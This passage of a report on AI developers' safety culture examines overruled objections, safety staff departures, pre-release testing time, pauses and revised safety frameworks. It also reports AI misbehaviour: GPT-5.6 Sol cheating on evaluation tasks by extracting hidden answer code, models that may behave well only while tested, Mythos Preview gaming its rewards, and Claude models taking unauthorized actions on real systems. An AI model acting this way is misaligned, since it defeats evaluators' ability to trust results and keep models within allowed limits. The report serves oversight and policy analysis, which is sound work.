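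The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends removing leadership's power to override the advisory group. The argument for keeping that power is that an identifiable person should be accountable for the decision, and a committee with a veto can block a release without bearing the consequences. A veto would also achieve little if the chief executive could replace the members who used it, so the appointment process matters as much as the veto power.

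An auditor could already check how often leadership departed from the group's advice, and on what grounds, by comparing each recommendation with the eventual decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks. These rules may change, since Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

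Less is public about the other three. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly, but the company has since rewritten the policy. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies, if any, could halt a release independently of executives. At Meta, a leadership team decides. The institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

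### Disputes over releases at OpenAI

The best-known disputes all concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because its former executives testified under oath in a lawsuit. The absence of similar stories about its rivals is therefore weak evidence that they handle objections better.

In the earliest dispute, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the test, but in June 2024 it confirmed to The New York Times that it had used the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The evidence is strong because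 Microsoft admitted the main facts. However, a count of overruled objections would have missed the episode, because without a review the safety board had no chance to object.

A second dispute about the same board emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, a news summary, reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer and made sure the model went to the board anyway. But Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sarkari Forms, reposting another account, reports that former board member Tasha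 McCauley linked that model to a launch in India.

Murati testified under oath and by name, so her account is stronger evidence than an anonymous report. But she was recalling events from years earlier, and it is unclear from the brief summaries of the testimony whether all three people meant the same launch. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A dated entry in the board's log would settle whether the review took place.

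The evidence on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is weaker. Two months later, The Washington Post quoted anonymous employees who said the company had rushed its safety testing to meet the launch date and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts indicate that staff were under pressure, but neither shows that anyone formally asked for a delay and was overruled.

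A February 2026 dispute at OpenAI was about a product feature, AI-written erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plan to allow the feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". No public document shows how OpenAI answered her objection. The Preparedness Framework would not have required an answer, because it covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A log limited to those risks would therefore have omitted the dispute.

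Later in 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, and 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). In a contrasting case, caution prevailed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company delayed parts of that model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. This is the company's own account, written after a public breach, and it does not mention whether anyone inside had asked for a longer delay.

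### What an auditor could count

An auditor with access to a log of objections could take these measures from it:

| Measure | Possible warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | Almost none over several launches | Staff may be settling disagreements informally |
| Share upheld | A steep fall | Managers can add one token test and record the objection as upheld |
| Share overruled by someone responsible for the launch | A rise | A formally separate decision-maker may still report to that person |
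| Concerns overruled more than once | The same concern at several launches | Rewording can hide a repeat, and a persistent objector can be wrong every time |
| Time to answer | Answers that arrive after the launch | A quick dismissal looks efficient |
| Overruled objections later proved right | More than managers expected | Harm may go unnoticed or take years to appear |

The log will not contain objections that people kept to themselves. To find these, an auditor would have to ask staff in confidence whether they had wanted to object to a recent launch but did not. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) provide for discussions between outside assessors and employees, which may make it possible to ask.

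An auditor can test managers' judgment by checking whether objectors later proved right, but only for objections that managers overruled. If managers delay a launch and fix the problem, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The sample will also be small. If managers overrule 12 objections in a year and each has a 10 percent chance of being right, three or more will prove right about 11 percent of the time, even if the managers judged every risk correctly. One bad year would therefore not show that they were reckless. Decision-makers could help by writing down, when they overrule an objection, how likely they think it is to be right and what evidence would show that. After several years, an auditor could compare those estimates with what happened.

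## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

Safety staff who object repeatedly without effect can resign. Outsiders rarely see records of objections, but they usually hear when a well-known safety researcher leaves an AI developer, so departures have become one of the most widely cited signs of trouble. They are easy to misread because people often leave healthy companies too.

### The record since 2024

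OpenAI has the longest public record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024. In May the company lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported. OpenAI dissolved the team, which had never received the 20 percent of computing power that the company had promised it, according to a later Fortune report. In October 2024 it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, was leaving. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work.)

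In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. Kokotajlo's estimate is unusually useful because it includes the size of the group, but he was a critic who had left in April and could not speak for everyone who resigned. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so dissolving a team doesn't always end its research.

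In February 2026 several people resigned publicly within days of one another. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The article also mentions exits from xAI. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected the company to abandon its promises about ads under commercial pressure. News coverage grouped these exits together as warnings about AI safety, but only Hitzig cited a specific company decision, and it did not concern dangerous capabilities.

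Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two team leaders still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Agreement from current employees is valuable because they have more to lose than someone who has already left. Their public agreement also suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic felt free to speak.

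David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he explained in an Atlantic essay in October, bears more directly on safety culture. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without taking enough care. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

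Robinson objected to a way of working that depends on fixing problems after they appear, and he did not blame individuals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. An auditor could easily check this against the company's staff records.

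### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Citing The Wall Street Journal, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

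The following week the researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their explanations differ:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the breach. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
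- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

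The three also denied leaking information to the press. They mentioned rumours about a board-level memo and said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, calling the matter a breach of trust and saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further detail. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

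The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. The company evidently tolerated that post for some time, which gives its denial a little support. To go further, an investigator would need to know what the written rules were at the time and whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

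The effect on colleagues may not depend on the company's motive. The three researchers wrote that if conduct considered normal one month could end a career the next, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They no longer work there and have an interest in this interpretation, so their letter can't establish how many people are afraid. But such fear is plausible, especially among staff whose work requires them to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing clear rules for such contacts, as the researchers asked.

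They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. In September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### What a departure can mean

A departure can be a sign of lost trust. Someone who understands the safeguards may conclude that managers will not maintain them, and resign after trying to change their minds. A departure can also weaken the safeguards directly, because the company loses knowledge even if the person leaves on excellent terms. A successor can read the old safety reports, but may not know which tests the team considered doubtful or which problems it had promised to revisit. A dismissal or an angry exit may also frighten the remaining staff, who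 may then report fewer near misses.

A resignation can also have an ordinary explanation. A rival may offer much more money, or a researcher may want to start a company, as Sutskever did soon after leaving OpenAI. Work at an AI developer can be exhausting even when the employer is careful. People in this field also change jobs often. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

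A simple count of resignations can mislead because it ignores why people left. Goldman's article includes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman among the departures, but when he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason. Leike also went to Anthropic, for nearly the opposite reason. Both men continued to do safety research, so OpenAI's loss was not a loss to the whole industry.

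### Does turnover come before accidents?

Some of the best evidence comes from health care, where regulators regularly inspect many similar workplaces. Antwi and Bowblis (2018) studied nursing homes in California. A badly run home may both drive nurses away and neglect its patients, so to isolate the effect of turnover they used changes in unemployment, since fewer nurses quit when other jobs are scarce. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in turnover led to about 2.2 more violations per annual inspection, an increase of roughly 19 percent. The evidence that turnover also increased deaths was only suggestive.

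Bae, Mark and Fried (2010) found that hospital units with a little turnover had fewer patient falls than units with none, so more turnover is not always worse. New colleagues can bring fresh knowledge and question old habits, which would matter in a team where deviating from procedure has become normal.

Resignations could serve as a warning even if they don't cause accidents, since poor management might lead to both. But like the survey research, this evidence concerns small failures rather than disasters, and an evaluation team differs greatly from a hospital ward. NASA's deep staff cuts before Columbia are closer in some respects, but they are one case, and NASA chose to make them.

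Little retention data exists for AI developers. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its staff over two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. If staff left at a steady rate, yearly turnover would be about 11 percent at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI. SignalFire's estimates cover all kinds of employees, so they do not show whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues, and no developer appears to publish that comparison.

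### How many departures are unusual?

A hypothetical safety team of 50 with yearly turnover of 15 percent loses 7.5 people a year on average. If people leave independently and the company fills each post immediately, the team will lose 12 or more people in about 8 percent of years by chance alone. If ten developers each have such a team, at least one will lose 12 or more in about 56 percent of years. A journalist who reports on whichever team is losing the most people will therefore often find an alarming story even if nothing has changed at any of the developers.

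A threshold of 12 departures a year could still be useful to someone watching a single team. If the team's turnover doubled to 30 percent, it would lose 12 or more people in about 82 percent of years.

The number of departures is hard to interpret without the size of the team. If the team grew to 100 and turnover stayed at 15 percent, it would lose 15 people a year, twice as many as before. By contrast, the losses that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI were too large to dismiss as ordinary turnover. Again assuming that departures are independent, a group of 30 with 15 percent yearly turnover would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 14 or more people in a year.

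The assumption that people leave independently is weak, because friends follow one another to a new employer and the loss of a respected leader can prompt others to leave. Clusters are therefore more common than a calculation based on it suggests. A cluster shows that people had a shared reason, but not what it was. In 2024 the shared reason could have been distrust of OpenAI's management, better prospects at Anthropic, or both.

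Other details can be more informative than the number of departures. The table compares two imaginary teams of 50 over a year.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who left | 12 | 6 |
| Their combined years at the company | 12 | 24 |
| Team leaders among them | 0 | 3 |
| Leavers who cited distrust of management on safety | 1 | 4 |
| Posts still empty after six months | 1 | 5 |

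Team B has probably suffered more damage than Team A, although Team A would get the worse headline. Team B lost twice as much experience, and most of those who left had a related complaint. The empty posts are especially informative because they reflect the company's choices as well as those of the people who left. Managers who value the work will usually try to replace people who leave. However, experienced evaluators are hard to find, so an auditor should check whether the company is advertising the jobs at competitive pay before blaming its priorities.

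The reasons staff give for leaving are more useful when they are specific. An investigator can look for evidence of a skipped test, a broken promise or an ignored objection, but a general warning that AI may end humanity gives them nothing specific to look for.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Until May 2024, the public had little chance of hearing why people left OpenAI. Since at least 2019, the company had required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many, this equity was most of their total pay. The practice became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

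The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied. Some of the later increase in criticism may also reflect former staff's new freedom to speak rather than a decline in safety. Similarly, a developer that enforces strict agreements can look calmer than one that lets people talk. An auditor should find out what departing staff had to sign before comparing their public statements.

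Equity can keep employees quiet even without an agreement requiring it, since their shares lose value if the company does badly. An employee who distrusts management may also stay until the shares are easy to sell, so a low departure rate before a public listing could be misleading, and a wave of exits afterwards may have more to do with money than with safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, according to Nolan.

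Former employees who do speak face suspicion about their motives. According to ifanr, some readers of Robinson's essay said that people who leave for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Others replied that only people with money can afford to speak, and that being rich does not make them wrong. Disclosure would help readers judge a person's incentives, but owning shares would not change whether a checkable claim is true, such as Robinson's about the lack of colleagues from other safety-critical industries.

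Publicity also affects which departures people hear about. A team leader who posts a dramatic warning can reach millions of people, while a contractor who stops testing models because nobody reads the results may tell only a few friends. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post went viral. That attention may encourage others to explain their resignations publicly, which would make departures look more frequent even if the same number of people were leaving. Confidential exit interviews by an outside body would reach people who leave quietly, if the developer released everyone from any promise not to criticize it.

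## Time allowed for testing before release

An evaluation team can lose testing time even if it keeps all its members. Rasmussen's model predicts that pressure to reduce cost and effort will shorten tests. Testing time is also easier for outsiders to measure than distrust is, but there are several ways to measure it, and most of the dates needed are private.

### What can be timed

Four intervals are worth recording:

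- The time from the finished model to its release. Developers seldom publish the date on which they stopped changing a model. The release date can be unclear too, because some models go to selected users before everyone else.
- The time from outside testers' first access to release. System cards and testers' reports sometimes include it, and it accounts for most of the public figures.
- The time from the last evaluation to the release decision. No developer appears to publish this.
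- The time from first internal use to first evaluation. This also appears to be private.

People need time to read the test results before making a decision. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes specialist teams writing a report and another team criticizing it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards the model needed.

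Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. Some models are never released, so their testing time can't be measured against a release date. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company planned to use only internally. Since the July incident, OpenAI has changed the order of testing and internal use for its Astra models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a period of restricted use before wider internal access. An auditor could check both rules against dated records.

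### From months to days at OpenAI

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. It quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

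Eight is a fair number of sources, and at least one of them was still testing models. But the GPT-4 baseline is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state how long any of them had access. The blogger miclchen collected the public dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand.

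The same list suggests that much of the drop came before 2025. Outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its May 2024 launch. By September, METR had only six days with o1-preview, and its tests ended three days before release. OpenAI staff said the company had rushed GPT-4o's testing, though, so a long period of outside access doesn't rule out rushed internal testing.

METR's experience with o3 and o4-mini, released days after the Financial Times story, also complicates it. METR had 15 days to test the models according to OpenAI's system card, and three weeks according to METR. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Other testers may still have had less than a week, since a developer can give each group a different amount of time.

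### What outside testers got

The table lists publicly available figures for models from 2025 and 2026. Most come from miclchen, who quotes the documents in the last column. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio tests whether models could help with biological threats.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time or access | Source |
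|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
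| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First version 12 days before launch; testing time not stated | System card |
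| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. If testers miss a dangerous ability for lack of time, their results can look the same as if the model didn't have it.

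The testing periods in the table are short but show no clear downward trend. The closest to a fair comparison is UK AISI's testing of two consecutive Anthropic models, for which it had 8 days (about six working days) and then three. The American institute had a week for each. For many other models, nobody published how long outside testers had access. If developers are more willing to publish longer periods, typical ones may be shorter than those in the table.

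Testers may also spend only a small part of the total time on the right model, as METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early version on November 4, 2025, and a second on November 7. OpenAI confirmed on November 11 that the second version was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. Most of the results in the final report date from after the bug warning, so "two weeks" greatly overstates the time spent producing them.

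Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. A tester's judgment that the time was too short is more informative than the number of days allowed, because the tester knows what the work required.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected US organizations could use the model, but the same was true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test. Anthropic's reason is not public, so this isn't good evidence of haste. Cases like this make averages of published testing periods misleading, because a tester with no access has no period to report.

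### Late and missing system cards

A hurried company may also publish its safety documents late, or not at all. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki, lists GPT-4.1 as a 2025 release without a technical safety report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

There can be a reasonable explanation for releasing a model without its own system card. OpenAI argued that an earlier Pro version was the same model with more computing power working in parallel, so the existing results were strong proxies and it did not repeat the tests. But extra computing power can improve a model's performance, including on dangerous tasks. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of o3-pro, another release without its own card, that if the company had skipped a full assessment to save time, it should say so.

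Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and published the report five days later. The company may have finished its analysis before the release, but people could use the model before outsiders could examine the argument that it was safe.

A system card published on time may still be unfinished. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it released the model, September 3, 2026. Six days later it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected health results from a misconfigured evaluation. Anthropic changed the Opus 4.6 card four times in the card's first month, mostly to make small corrections. An auditor should ask whether any of these corrections would have changed the release decision.

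### When less time is enough

A shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing. Software can run overnight what might take people weeks, so a company that automates its evaluations could halve the time without dropping any. The risk is that nobody looks closely at the results. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* complains that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude and that Anthropic's formal procedures were breaking down as its models improved. Anthropic recognized the issue, since the card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

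Testing also takes less work when a model differs little from its predecessor. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Other benchmarks and METR's impressions pointed to a mild improvement, so METR could build on its earlier risk assessment instead of starting again. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, likewise applies its figure of 20 business days only to "substantially novel systems".

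Developers can also test throughout training. Anthropic evaluated several versions of Opus 4.6 this way and used the highest score that any of them achieved. Using the highest score is cautious when testing for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't work for safeguards, because an earlier version's filters don't protect anyone if the company changes them before launch.

Testing time for safeguards should be measured from the last change to the release. For example, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

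### Why newer models may need more

More capable models can attempt longer tasks, which take longer to build, run and check. METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code containing the answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable.

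People have to review runs that may involve cheating, and faster computers don't shorten that work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff judged 14 of them genuine. At one hour per run, reviewing the flagged runs would take 27 hours. If a stronger model triggered three times as many flags and each run took three hours to read, the review would take 243 hours, or about six weeks for one person.

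Models that recognize tests may behave well only while someone is evaluating them. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and worried that later models might show less misbehavior because they had learned to hide it. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Extra weeks of testing with the same limited access would not solve this problem.

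A longer testing period also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that it ties up the developer's staff and can delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the public gets a different version from the one tested.

### Measures that adjust for the work

An auditor therefore can't judge whether testing was adequate from the number of days alone. The earlier worked example used the share of planned evaluations completed before the decision as its leading indicator. This measure adjusts for automation because it counts tests instead of time. The auditor could also track the share of results that came from the final model and the number of days between the last change to the model's safeguards and its release.

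The timing of discoveries may be more revealing than the length of testing. Suppose testers find eight serious problems in a model in the first week, three in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. Another model's testers find five in the first week and six in the second, and then the company releases it. The second model is more worrying mainly because its testers were still finding problems as fast as ever when they stopped, so there were probably more to find. If an automated system had found all 11 on the first day and nothing in the rest of the two weeks, that might have been enough time.

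Counting the problems found in testing only works if the effort stays roughly constant, since the count also falls when testers stop looking. The developer should record hours of testing alongside the problems found, and keep counting after release.

### What a delay can mean

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at times, which is evidence against a steady decline in caution. In July 2025, three months after the Financial Times report, Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) about a week before its planned launch. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes him saying the company needed time for more safety tests. He did not know how long they would take.

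The larger pauses came after the breach of July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the extended monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored, a substantial increase. The company set no public threshold for restarting the largest run.

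Astra's delay also had a different trigger. On August 7, OpenAI said its own tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, so the company is not the only source. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later and confirmed that it had reached the Critical level. An evaluation triggered an existing rule, which is how a safeguard should work. But the decision came less than a month after the breach, when ignoring the result would have been unusually hard.

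Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause. After its models gained unauthorized access to real systems, the company stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training had resumed by September 1, while some high-risk environments were still awaiting review or better monitoring. Pausing evaluations prevents accidents during testing, but it leaves less time to test unless the release is also delayed.

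All the 2026 pauses except Astra's were responses to incidents. Anthropic described two earlier decisions that are better evidence of how a company acts when there has been no incident. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using.

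Even the April freeze partly reflects an earlier failure. Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and staff had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its monitors as false positives. To its credit, the company caught the resulting backlog itself. The training run delay it mentioned to Axios in November could be a clearer example of caution, if no incident prompted it.

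Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign. Axios reports her argument that it matters whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay by a fixed amount. Counting delays would not measure this, because a developer that plans one week of testing and takes three could present the extra two as caution, despite testing for less time than one that planned four weeks and finished on schedule. An auditor would need the original schedule, the actual testing time, and the reason for any difference.

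## Revised safety commitments

OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 because its own Preparedness Framework required it to. Such a rule works only while it stays in the framework, and the company can remove it. Revision alone is not a bad sign, since all 12 frontier safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 provide for it. The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare an old rule with its replacement, which they can rarely do with a company's internal decisions.

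### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework took effect on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and limited the development and release of models according to how risky they were. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors, on the grounds that it had to respond to changes in what other developers were doing. If one of them releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to meet four conditions:

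- It confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Because OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders could at least count how often it uses the clause. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other conditions were met, just after a rival's launch had given it a commercial reason to decide that they were.

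Critics objected to the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that they also objected to a change that made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The same revision tightened another rule by adding reports on how OpenAI designs its safeguards. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the new version was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not worked out how to handle models at the "Critical" level. Sixteen months later, the framework delayed Astra over that level, so the commitment had some force.

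### Rules that can loosen without an edit

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers. OpenAI had earlier loosened its rules in the same area.

Meta commits to stop developing a model if it reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But in the text that METR quotes, the thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that would enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely, which would loosen the rule without any change to its text.

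Other developers avoid this by using a baseline that doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

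### Anthropic's security standard

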